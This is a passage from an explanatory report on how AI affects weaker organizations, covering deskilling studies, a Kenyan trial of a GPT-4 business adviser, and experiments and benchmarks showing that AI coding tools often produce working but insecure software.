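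All four groups of researchers tested people within minutes, so the delay before testing cannot explain why their results conflict. The results also don't show what happens after a year of daily use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a gap between two kinds of evidence. Trials can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

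### Professionals over months and years

The best field evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Many clinics now use software that draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. This is a different kind of AI from a chatbot, and the doctor still does most of the work.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI software; the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarizes their results. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software. They may have missed about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would once have found. But the study had no control group,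 so the drop could also reflect a change in the patients or the season.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 27 and 28 percent. On average, neither group gained or lost skill, but three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the final period, so a modest change could have gone undetected. In a smaller study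 of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI performed better later.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the months when their unaided results fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. An outage is more like the Polish case, because people who are used to having help lose it with no time to readjust.

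People can also lose a skill for good. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm whose software had automated one accounting process for years. When the firm switched to a less automated program, its accountants could no longer do the process. One of them said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." The paper describes a loop in which people who rely on the software pay less attention to what it does and check its results less carefully, and so come to rely on it more. Workers and managers may not notice, because the software keeps producing good results until somebody replaces it. The study covered only one firm, and the software was older than generative AI, but a chatbot can take over a much wider range of tasks.

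### When one person's skill is the only safeguard

A one-person accounting practice loses a skill when its owner does, while a large firm can lose it in one office and still have it in another.

An outage immediately shows whether people can do the work without AI. Some work can wait until the AI is back, but a court deadline or a sick patient can't. A client's question can show it too. If a bookkeeper pastes in an AI-written tax plan and the client phones to ask about it, the bookkeeper has to explain it unaided, like the Argentines whose boss had not read the email. The Argentines who had used AI heavily and hurried did no better than if they had never had it.

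A wrong answer from the AI is more dangerous because it comes without warning. Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 of the bookkeeper's jobs. If the bookkeeper catches four of them, one reaches a client. If the bookkeeper loses practice and catches only two, three reach clients, even though the AI is as good as before. In a larger firm, a colleague who can still catch four mistakes in five would reduce those three to fewer than one on average. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost the most in this ability to find mistakes.

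Better AI could make up for the loss. In the same example, if the AI made one mistake in every 100 jobs instead of five, fewer errors would reach clients than at the start, even if the bookkeeper caught only two in five mistakes. Models have improved that much on many tasks. People also rightly let some skills go, and few drivers regret being unable to drive a manual car. But the bookkeeper is still responsible for the remaining mistakes, which are likely to be the subtle ones.

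Many low-capacity organizations also have little skill to lose, so their greater risk is that nobody ever acquires it. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants' new abilities did not last once they no longer had the AI, which Wiles and colleagues therefore compared to an exoskeleton. If an owner hires someone like this and hands over the business after two years of good work, that person may still have only a beginner's skills without AI.

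Understanding the AI's work need not take long. In the programming experiment, the two people who questioned the assistant about its code took four and a half minutes longer than those who only pasted it in, and scored more than twice as high. But an owner who is also the receptionist and the bookkeeper may not have that time on every job, and the finished work looks the same either way. Neither the Turkish students nor the accountants noticed what they had lost, so an owner who wants to know whether they have lost skill may need to do an occasional job without AI, when no deadline depends on it.

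## When does AI help strong performers more than weak ones?

Unlike support agents, business owners have to choose which problems to work on and which AI suggestions to follow. In the best-known trial of AI advice for business owners, the weaker businesses ended up worse off.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners across Kenya through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The owners ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and cybercafes, and most earned between $15 and $340 a month.

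After three rounds of surveys in mid-2023, the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. It was instructed to avoid costly solutions and to answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to get more detail. A five-minute introduction warned them that the advice might be wrong.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Owners rarely read such guides, and only one of the 640 later mentioned them. The guides served as a placebo, so that both groups would feel they had received help and have equal reason to report good results.

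Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed owners four more times about their sales and profits in the past week and month. They combined the answers into one index and split the owners into a weaker and a stronger half based on their results before the trial. The ranges in the table cover the effects that are reasonably consistent with the data.

| | Effect of the adviser, in standard deviations | Range |
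|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. Weaker owners' revenue and profits were about 8 percent lower than those of similar owners without it, while stronger owners' were about 15 percent higher. The figures changed a little between versions of the paper. A later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* put the gap between the adviser's effects on the two groups at nearly 0.25 standard deviations and the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10 percent. In the journal version, Otis and colleagues report a gap of just over 0.20 standard deviations.

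If the stronger owners' gain is real, it matches the 10 to 15 percent that good human training programs achieve. The adviser cost a few dollars per owner, while training usually costs hundreds.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues analyzed all 4,810 messages to the adviser to see whether weaker and stronger owners used it differently. The median weaker owner sent 9 messages and the median stronger owner sent 8.5. Both groups asked about the same mix of topics, such as farming, finance and finding customers. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49 percent of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger group. Predictions based on the adviser's answers were no better.

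Weaker and stronger owners made different changes to their businesses. Owners received about 24 suggestions on average and could carry out only a few. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, about 53 percent of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when surveyed about their changes, compared with 41 percent of those without it. Stronger owners with the adviser showed no such increase. They used about 20 percent more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes fitted their particular businesses. One started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a source of power for blackouts.

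The researchers conclude that weaker owners chose generic advice, which cut their income or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. But according to the appendix, 55 percent of stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned discounts or advertising, so the weaker owners who had it were only catching up with what stronger owners already did. Perhaps stronger owners know when a discount will pay for itself, or can better afford one that doesn't. The losses may also have had another cause, because the researchers inferred the link between discounts and losses without tracing it owner by owner.

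### The milk seller and the fast-food owner

The appendix prints two owners' conversations in full. One owner, a milk seller from the weaker half, had raised prices after a supplier did, and customers had left. The adviser suggested explaining the increase, selling smaller quantities and giving loyalty points. When the seller asked for more on pricing, it added bulk discounts and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. If the seller paid 50 shillings a liter and charged 60, a 10 percent discount would take 6 of the 10 shillings of profit, and the seller would need to sell two and a half times as much milk to earn the same. Giving away a second liter would lose 40 shillings on every pair.

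The seller never mentioned trying those offers and instead asked what else to sell. The adviser gave five ideas, and the seller picked other dairy products. The adviser recommended asking customers first and starting with a small quantity. The seller later said that they had no reliable supplier and that customers disliked the new products, then reported that yogurt had failed. The adviser offered five more ideas, starting with making cheese. Six of the seller's ten messages were a single digit.

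The fast-food owner, from the stronger half, worked beside a minibus terminus with many competitors. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty program and community events. The owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for low- and middle-income customers and that community events cost money. The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards. The owner discussed the ideas with staff, tried one special meal, and reported fair returns. Before changing the whole menu, the owner noted that many customers were travelers passing through, whose opinions might be a poor guide.

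The fast-food owner kept telling the adviser things it could not have known, and the adviser's suggestions became more practical. The milk seller mostly picked from the adviser's lists. But these are two of 275 conversations, and weaker and stronger owners typed numbers about equally often. The fast-food owner also had a team to consult, and the milk seller may not have.

### The researchers first explained the gap differently

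In February 2024, Otis and colleagues circulated a draft with the same results but a different explanation. They argued that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. A shop with no customers, for example, may need money more than advice. To measure difficulty, they compared each question's meaning with two sample questions, one from a business in deep trouble and one from a business with few worries. One of the hardest questions came from a shop owner trying to avoid bankruptcy, and one of the easiest came from a cereal seller who wanted to expand. Weaker owners' questions were closer to the troubled end by about 0.22 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

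The next version of the paper explained the difference by which of the AI's suggestions people chose. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, Klinger (2024) pointed out that the interpretation had changed significantly, but that the paper was still the first and best evidence on AI advice for very small firms.

Random assignment supports the finding that the adviser affected the two halves differently, but it doesn't support either explanation, because the researchers worked those out afterwards from the same chats. Both could be partly right. The statistical model found no clear difference between the groups' questions, but its margin of error was about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a modest difference in difficulty.

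### How strong is the finding?

Otis and colleagues decided before they had results to compare weaker and stronger owners, so they did not pick this comparison because it looked interesting in the data. They also planned comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no difference in either. After they adjusted for running several tests, the weaker owners' loss and the gap between weaker and stronger owners were still statistically significant, but the stronger owners' gain was not. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI advice can hurt weak businesses than that it helps strong ones.

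The result also depends on how the researchers measured performance. They had planned to calculate the index both in shillings and on a log-like scale, which compares percentage changes. The log-like scale gave weaker results, and they set it aside because it gives enormous weight to businesses that report zero sales. That is a good reason, but a result that held on both scales would be more convincing.

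Owners reported their own revenue and profits, often from memory. A wish to please the researchers cannot easily explain why the weaker owners reported lower figures. But an owner who had started adding up costs on the adviser's suggestion might report a lower profit from an unchanged business. Two months is also a short time, because an owner pays for advertising or new stock at once and the customers may come later.

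"Weak" here means low revenue and profit. A capable person with a new shop would count as weak, so the trial does not directly measure competence. Some owners in both groups already used AI before the trial. The appendix reports that 36 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, but the researchers' article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that 80 percent had never used such a tool. If the appendix is right, the trial compared a specialized adviser with whatever help the owners were already getting.

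A current model would probably make fewer poor suggestions and ask better questions than GPT-4, which is several generations old. It might also read the owner's accounts, which the Kenyan adviser could not. But the owner would still have to tell it anything the accounts leave out.

Newer trials will test whether the Kenyan result holds elsewhere. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) is a registered trial that will measure sales, profits and management quality, with a final survey in 2027. The trial also shows owners how their firms compare with others in their industry, to correct overconfidence. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Those that learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI found 44 percent more uses for it, mainly in product development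 and strategy. These startups are far from low-capacity organizations, yet even they had overlooked many uses until they saw examples.

### Other work in which the strong gained more

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) compares ten experiments on generative AI. Three of them, the Kenyan trial and experiments in investment analysis and debating, found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. The other seven found that it narrowed the gap, in advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving.

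Roldan (2024) found that the more able competitors in a university debating contest gained more from AI, according to a summary by Cruces and colleagues. They also describe a study of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and colleagues (2026). Experienced developers made most of the productivity gains, and there was little evidence that early-career developers benefited.

Daniotti and colleagues' result for developers conflicts with three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, also in that summary. In those experiments, 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with an AI coding assistant, and the less experienced ones gained more. Cui and colleagues assigned the tool at random, so they have stronger evidence that it caused the gains. Daniotti and colleagues studied far more people, but developers who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

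In investing, debating and running a shop, many answers sound reasonable, and it takes time or a loss to find out which were wrong. All three are also competitive. An opponent can easily prepare for an argument that occurs to every AI user, and a discount attracts fewer customers if the shop next door offers one too. A support agent, by contrast, sees within minutes whether a reply solved the customer's problem, and does not have to outdo anyone.

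Who decides how to use the AI also matters. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on a large online retailer that built AI into several of its sales processes. The benefits seemed largest for the people who had faced the most difficulty before. They did not have to sort good suggestions from bad, because the retailer had chosen what the AI would do.

### A model with two skills

Benzell and Myers offer a simple model of why the same technology can narrow the gap between strong and weak performers in one place and widen it in another. In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and a person has a skill level in each. Output is the square root of the product of the two levels, so being excellent at one task only partly makes up for being poor at the other. AI can do a task at some level, and people use it only if that level is higher than their own.

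Suppose one skill is doing the work, such as drafting a business plan, and the other is judging whether the result is right. A weak owner is at level 4 in both, so their output is the square root of 4 × 4, or 4. A strong owner is at level 9 in both, so their output is 9. An AI system can draft the plan but cannot judge whether it suits the business. The table shows what happens as the AI's drafting improves.

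| AI's level at drafting | Weak owner's output | Strong owner's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At level 9, the AI drafts as well as the strong owner, who gains nothing from it, while the weak owner moves up from 4 to 6. The customer-support assistant, which learned from the best agents, was probably near this point. Beyond level 9, both owners leave the drafting to the AI and differ only in judgment. Each further improvement in drafting helps the owner with better judgment more, so the gap between them starts to grow, and by level 36 it is wider than it was without AI.

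Benzell and Myers find that the gap shrinks and then grows in many of the cases they study, so an experiment that showed AI narrowing a gap in 2023 may be a poor guide to the effects of a much better model. But the floor still rises in the example. The weak owner's output triples from 4 to 12, going from less than half of the strong owner's output to two thirds of it.

AI that can also judge would help the weak owner in the example. If the AI drafts at level 16 and judges at level 9, both owners produce 12 and the gap disappears. Benzell and Myers conclude that the quickest way to close a gap is for AI to improve evenly across tasks.

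The second is a weak owner with different weaknesses. Suppose a mechanic knows exactly how a machine can injure someone but writes badly. The mechanic drafts at level 4 and judges at level 9, for an output of 6. AI that drafts at level 16 raises the output to 12, the same as the strong owner's. A small firm that understands its work but cannot write it down should therefore gain far more than one that lacks the knowledge.

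How common such people are depends on whether skills go together. Among 1,618 Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, the college entrance test, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlation was much weaker among people who work in legal services. Test scores only roughly measure skill at doing and judging, but they suggest that people who are weak at one mental task are often weak at others.

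Benzell and Myers's model assumes that people know how good the AI is and use it only where it does better than they would. Nobody in the model loses from AI, so it can't produce the Kenyan result. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the Kenyan trial and the Boston Consulting Group experiment seem to break this assumption.

People lose from advice only when they act on suggestions that are worse than their own plans. Suppose an adviser makes five suggestions that would change an owner's profit by +20, +10, 0, −10 and −20 percent. An owner who picks one at random sees no change in profit on average. An owner who can recognize the two harmful suggestions and picks at random from the rest gains 10 percent on average. If the two harmful suggestions are also the most familiar, an owner who prefers familiar ideas loses 15 percent on average. The weaker Kenyan owners lost money, so random choice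 among a balanced set of suggestions cannot explain their results. Either the typical suggestion was bad for businesses like theirs, or they tended to choose the harmful ones.

### Is choosing the scarce skill?

Otis and colleagues favor the second explanation. In their article for managers, they argue that AI makes plausible ideas easy to get, so an owner's results depend more on the judgment to pick the right ones. If they are right, open-ended advice is a poor way to help low-capacity organizations, which are short of that judgment.

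Money is the most obvious rival explanation. A stronger business can buy stock for a new product, wait for customers and survive if none come, while a weaker one may choose a discount because it needs no money up front. Its owner might recognize the best suggestion but be unable to afford it. Skill at carrying out a plan could matter too, since two shops can start the same delivery service and only one may run it well. Otis and colleagues say they do not know whether better choices would have prevented the losses or whether the weaker owners differed in more basic ways.

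Human mentors may also help strong firms and harm weak ones. According to the February 2024 draft, most studies of human business training have not reported results separately for weaker and stronger firms.

A trial could test this by giving some weak owners an AI adviser and others the same adviser plus help choosing which advice to follow, such as an hour with an experienced trader. If the second group avoided the losses, poor judgment would be the likely cause. The researchers also suggest cheaper help that the Kenyan trial did not test, including a checklist before any big decision, warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and an adviser that can see the firm's accounts.

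In the meantime, they expect most people to get more from AI on narrow tasks, such as summarizing a document or writing more clearly, than on questions that need a lot of knowledge about the business. By that reasoning, the milk seller could safely have used AI to write the notice explaining the higher price, but needed to check the supplier's bill with a calculator before following its advice on the price.

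## Does AI help produce secure software or only software that works?

The Kenyan milk seller soon found out that customers did not want the yogurt. A business with insecure software may not find out for years, because a program can do everything its owner wants and still let a stranger read the customer records. Anyone can see whether a program runs, but it takes expertise to spot a security flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Software is therefore a good test of whether AI improves weak organizations' work or only makes it look better.

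### Two early experiments that disagreed

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each prone to a common security mistake. About 85 percent were university students, and the rest wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows the share of answers without security mistakes, including some answers that did not work properly.

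| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message, to prove who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People without AI did better on four of the five tasks, though few people in either group did well. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The unaided group was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points of its results, and the gap between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for training and experience.

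The experiment is more useful for showing how people went wrong. In the signing task, one participant got code from the assistant that would not run. The participant identified the missing library from the error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The signatures worked, but the answer was insecure. Most people with AI who failed this task had used a library with an unsafe source of random numbers, which can let an attacker forge signatures. The documentation for such libraries often includes a warning, but people who let the assistant choose the library had no reason to read it.

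On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. One participant, unsure what kind of number an encryption key had to be, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." People with some security experience copied less. On the database task, they pasted in 7 percent of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25 percent for those without it.

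Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions, or small units of code, for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Half had an AI assistant, based on a smaller Codex model, that suggested the next lines as they typed. Three of the researchers then read every submission together and marked the flaws.

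Students with AI wrote 124 functions that passed the basic tests, compared with 84 by students without it. Working functions averaged about the same number of severe flaws, 2.24 with AI and 2.14 without. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that AI had raised the number of severe flaws per line of code by no more than 10 percent, if at all. They also traced the flaws in the AI group's code and found that students had typed 60 percent of the code and introduced 63 percent of the flaws, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as theirs.

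The programming language probably explains part of the disagreement, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C. Their assistant often answered the C task in the wrong language, though, and nobody pasted its output directly into an answer. In C, the most common mistake was forgetting to check that a memory address was valid, which students did with or without AI. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on a single decision, such as which encryption method to use, and the assistant made that decision for people who might otherwise have looked it up. Time may also have mattered, since people have more chance to reconsider their code in two weeks than in two hours.

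### Forty-four freelancers, with and without Copilot

Both experiments used mostly students and models from before ChatGPT. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested people a small firm might hire. They recruited 44 professional developers through Freelancer, a website where clients hire programmers by the job, and paid each 100 Australian dollars.

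In the easier task, developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the harder one, they had to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers balanced which task came first and which was done with Copilot. They told all the developers that the code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

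| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Easier task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Harder task: working solutions | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Harder task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot doubled the number of working solutions to the harder task and cut the average time by almost two thirds. That is a large gain for a client, because a job that used to fail more than half the time now nearly always succeeds. But none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

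All 44 solutions to the easier task failed to check that the server's certificate named the website the program meant to reach. A certificate is a digital document that names a website and carries the approval of a trusted authority. When a program connects to a bank's server, it has to confirm both that the certificate is genuine and that it names the bank. If it skips the name, a criminal who runs an ordinary website can present that site's genuine certificate, and the program will accept it as the bank's. The criminal still has to get between the program and the bank, for example by running the Wi-Fi in a café, but can then read and change everything sent between them.

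A client who tried out the program would not notice the missing check, because the connection opens and the right data arrive. The harder task had similar flaws. Developers left the program's own password for Google's service in the source code or in an unencrypted file, so anyone who found it could impersonate the program. They also left out a code that ties Google's reply to the user's request.

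None of the unaided developers wrote a fully secure solution, so that measure could not have shown harm from AI. The researchers therefore also counted individual flaws, and some were slightly less common among Copilot users. For example, 18 of 22 Copilot users failed to rule out outdated encryption, compared with 19 of 22 developers without Copilot. Two unaided developers sent Google data with no encryption, and no Copilot user did. These differences could easily be due to chance. Mousavi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 people, in which Copilot improved security only on the harder problem.

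### Few developers noticed, and few asked

After each task, the developers rated whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed for only 11 of 88 attempts, 8 of the 44 without Copilot and 3 of the 44 with it. That difference may be chance too, though Perry and colleagues also found that people with AI were more confident. On the harder task, about three quarters of the Copilot users agreed that their solution was secure. These were working professionals who knew that the researchers would check, so a client who cannot read code is unlikely to judge its security any better.

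They seldom asked Copilot about security either. Seven developers mentioned it in their requests, and five of those had only copied the wording of the task. Another told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still accepted any certificate, genuine or fake. Copilot fixed that flaw when the developer asked it to double-check. The last developer asked for a security review of code that already worked, received sensible advice about storing passwords, and stopped without following it.

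Knowing about security does not seem to be enough to produce secure software with AI. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them included security requirements in their first request, even those who had explained the relevant dangers in the interview minutes earlier. Their years of experience without AI didn't reliably predict how well they did. The researchers think AI has moved security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. In a one-person business, the only review is whatever the same person does before delivering the work.

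Asking for a review can help a lot, though. Mousavi and colleagues added one message to 38 of the developers' saved chats, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it using security best practices. Copilot fixed outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases. It added the missing name check in 42 percent of cases and advised the developer to add it in just under half of the rest. It did much worse on the Gmail task, where it warned about badly stored passwords but neither fixed nor mentioned three other missing protections, including the code that ties Google's reply to the user's request.

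Anyone can type that message, so it is one of the few security measures available to a low-capacity organization. But a person who doesn't know what the review missed will probably feel safer after it than they should, because an incomplete list of improvements looks the same as a complete one.

### When the AI writes everything

Copilot users read at least some of the code, but many people now practise "vibe coding", which means describing the software they want in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. An AI agent reads the existing files, writes the code, runs it, and revises it until it works. An office manager with no training can produce a booking system this way, and its quality depends almost entirely on the agent.

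For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 186 cases from open-source projects in which a programmer had added a feature with a security flaw that was later repaired. They removed each feature, asked AI agents to write it again, and tested whether the new code worked and whether the flaw was back. The agent that completed the most tasks, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57 percent of them but secure working code for only 11.8 percent. No combination of agent and model they tested produced secure working code for more than 12.9 percent.

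In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a fake check in that case, so that every response takes about the same time. Without the fake check, an attacker can time the responses to learn which usernames exist, then target those accounts with scam emails or stolen passwords.

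Security hints did not help much. When the researchers told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When they asked it to identify the likely flaws itself, the share of secure solutions rose to 14.5 percent, but the share of working solutions fell from 57 to 50 percent.

These figures don't show that AI is worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks that human programmers had got wrong the first time, and other programmers would have got some of them right. The figures also don't apply to ordinary code, much of which has no such trap. But the tests check for one known flaw, so a solution that passes them may still have others.

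### Have newer models fixed the problem?

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI coding, has kept testing new models on these tasks. It uses stricter rules and does not count a solution if the model had evidently memorized the original repair. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists results for 21 combinations of agent and model up to May 2026, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) adds Anthropic's newer models. The table gives four of these results. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

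| Model and agent | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Agent | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

Between February and September, the share of secure solutions rose almost fivefold. Of the Fable 5.1 agent's working solutions, 43 percent avoided the flaw, compared with 14 percent for the Sonnet 4 agent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than Fable 5.1, and models released since September probably do better.

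The last column has changed much less. About half of all tasks still end in code that works but is insecure, as they did in February. Better models have nearly eliminated code that does not run, which everybody sees, but insecure code goes unnoticed because it works. The models also solve many more tasks securely, but for each flaw they learned to avoid, they got another piece of insecure code to run that would previously have failed.

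Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is less encouraging. Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, has tested more than 100 models and found an average security pass rate of 56 percent. Of the 11 models new to this year's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68 percent, and six scored between 50 and 53 percent. The average has barely improved from 55 percent a year earlier, when the best model scored 72 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Nearly all of the code compiled, meaning that a computer could run it.

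The trends probably differ partly because the two companies tested different things. Veracode gave its models no instructions about security and ran them without an agent, so they could not explore a project or run tests. Endor Labs used agents and told them to follow security best practices. Newer models may have become much better at security when asked for it but hardly improved otherwise. If so, Veracode's figure is the better guide for people who never think to ask. Endor Labs has also tested newer models, and the strongest of these raised its scores.

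Veracode's results also vary widely by type of flaw. Models passed 83 percent of tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form, and 87 percent of tests for weak encryption. Perry and colleagues' database task tested for SQL injection, so models have improved on that flaw since. But they passed only 15 percent of tests for cross-site scripting, in which text that one visitor submits runs as code in another visitor's browser. A model can memorize the standard way to write database commands that prevents SQL injection, but preventing cross-site scripting requires tracing where each piece of text came from, which may depend on code the model was not given.

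An organization that can't read code can't tell which programs are secure, whether the model scores 37 percent or 12. Endor Labs spent about $672 to have Fable 5.1 attempt 200 tasks, or about $10 for each secure solution. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates that human review of the same run would cost about $7,800, nearly twelve times as much, because a reviewer has to read every solution to find the secure ones. Endor Labs has an interest in making review look expensive, but a small firm paying for review would face the same problem.

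### Beginners wrote insecure code before AI

The evidence mostly supports the objection that inexperienced programmers have always written insecure code. The freelancers who worked without Copilot produced nothing fully secure, the students in *Lost at C* introduced most of the flaws in their code themselves, and only 3 of the 14 people who worked without AI in Perry and colleagues' study signed a message securely. So AI has probably not made a weak programmer's code much worse on the same task, and the latest models may well make it better.

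Even so, AI can increase the amount of insecure software in use. Code that doesn't run never reaches a customer, so beginners' incompetence used to keep many of their security mistakes from being released. In *Lost at C*, the students with AI had almost the same number of severe flaws per working function as the others, but they produced 48 percent more working functions, so their working code contained 278 severe flaws, compared with 180 in the other group's. Suppose 100 small firms each hire a freelancer for a job like the Gmail task. At the success rates Mousavi and colleagues found, about 45 firms would get a working program without Copilot and about 91 with it. If every program is insecure, as in the experiment, the number of firms running an insecure program roughly doubles, although no freelancer's work has become less secure.

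Whether those extra firms are worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose Ruth, the office manager, has an AI agent build a web page where the machinists can look up their payslips. If she would have hired a freelancer, she gets much the same security for less money. If she would have kept handing out paper, the firm gains a convenience, but its payslips can now leak to anyone on the internet. If she would have paid for a payroll service with its own security staff, the firm has replaced a strong organization's software with a weak one's. None of these experiments measured which of the three cases is most common, and that matters more to the floor of competence than any model's score.

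Ruth also can't program, unlike the people in most of these studies. Experienced developers, who gained most in the study by Daniotti and colleagues, can at least read the code an agent writes, but Ruth can only click through the page to see whether the payslips appear.

### What is known about breaches

Zhao and colleagues cite reports of AI-built programs that exposed their access keys in plain text and of faulty login systems, and say that criminals had exploited some of the flaws. The Next Web mentions vibe-coding platforms that leaked their customers' live projects. Both sources mention individual incidents only in passing, but the incidents match the laboratory evidence, since an exposed key is the same mistake the freelancers made with their passwords for Google's service.

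Individual incidents cannot show whether AI-built software gets breached more often than other software. Researchers would need to know what share of AI-built applications attackers have broken into, and the same share for applications that people of similar skill wrote by hand. These figures would be hard to collect. Companies rarely announce which parts of their code an AI wrote, and The Next Web reports that AI now writes about half of the code that programmers save to their projects, so few programs are entirely AI-written or entirely handwritten. A small firm may also never discover that somebody has copied its customer list. Reported breaches will therefore tend to be those that outsiders noticed, either because the firm was large or by chance.

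### The protection that nobody had to remember

All 44 freelancers failed to check the name on the certificate, but 41 did check that the certificate was genuine, because the Java tools they used do this automatically unless a developer writes extra code to turn it off. Developers have to know about the name check and add it themselves. Copilot made almost no difference to either check.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the makers of such tools should build them so that people without security training can use them safely. That would help a weak organization more than advice would, because it does not depend on anyone's judgment. The same could be true of AI agents. An agent that always stored passwords safely and reviewed its own code for security before calling it finished would protect Ruth as well as it would protect an expert. The review should be automatic because users who have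 to ask for one will do so only if they already suspect a problem.

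## Does AI make weak legal drafting better or only more convincing?

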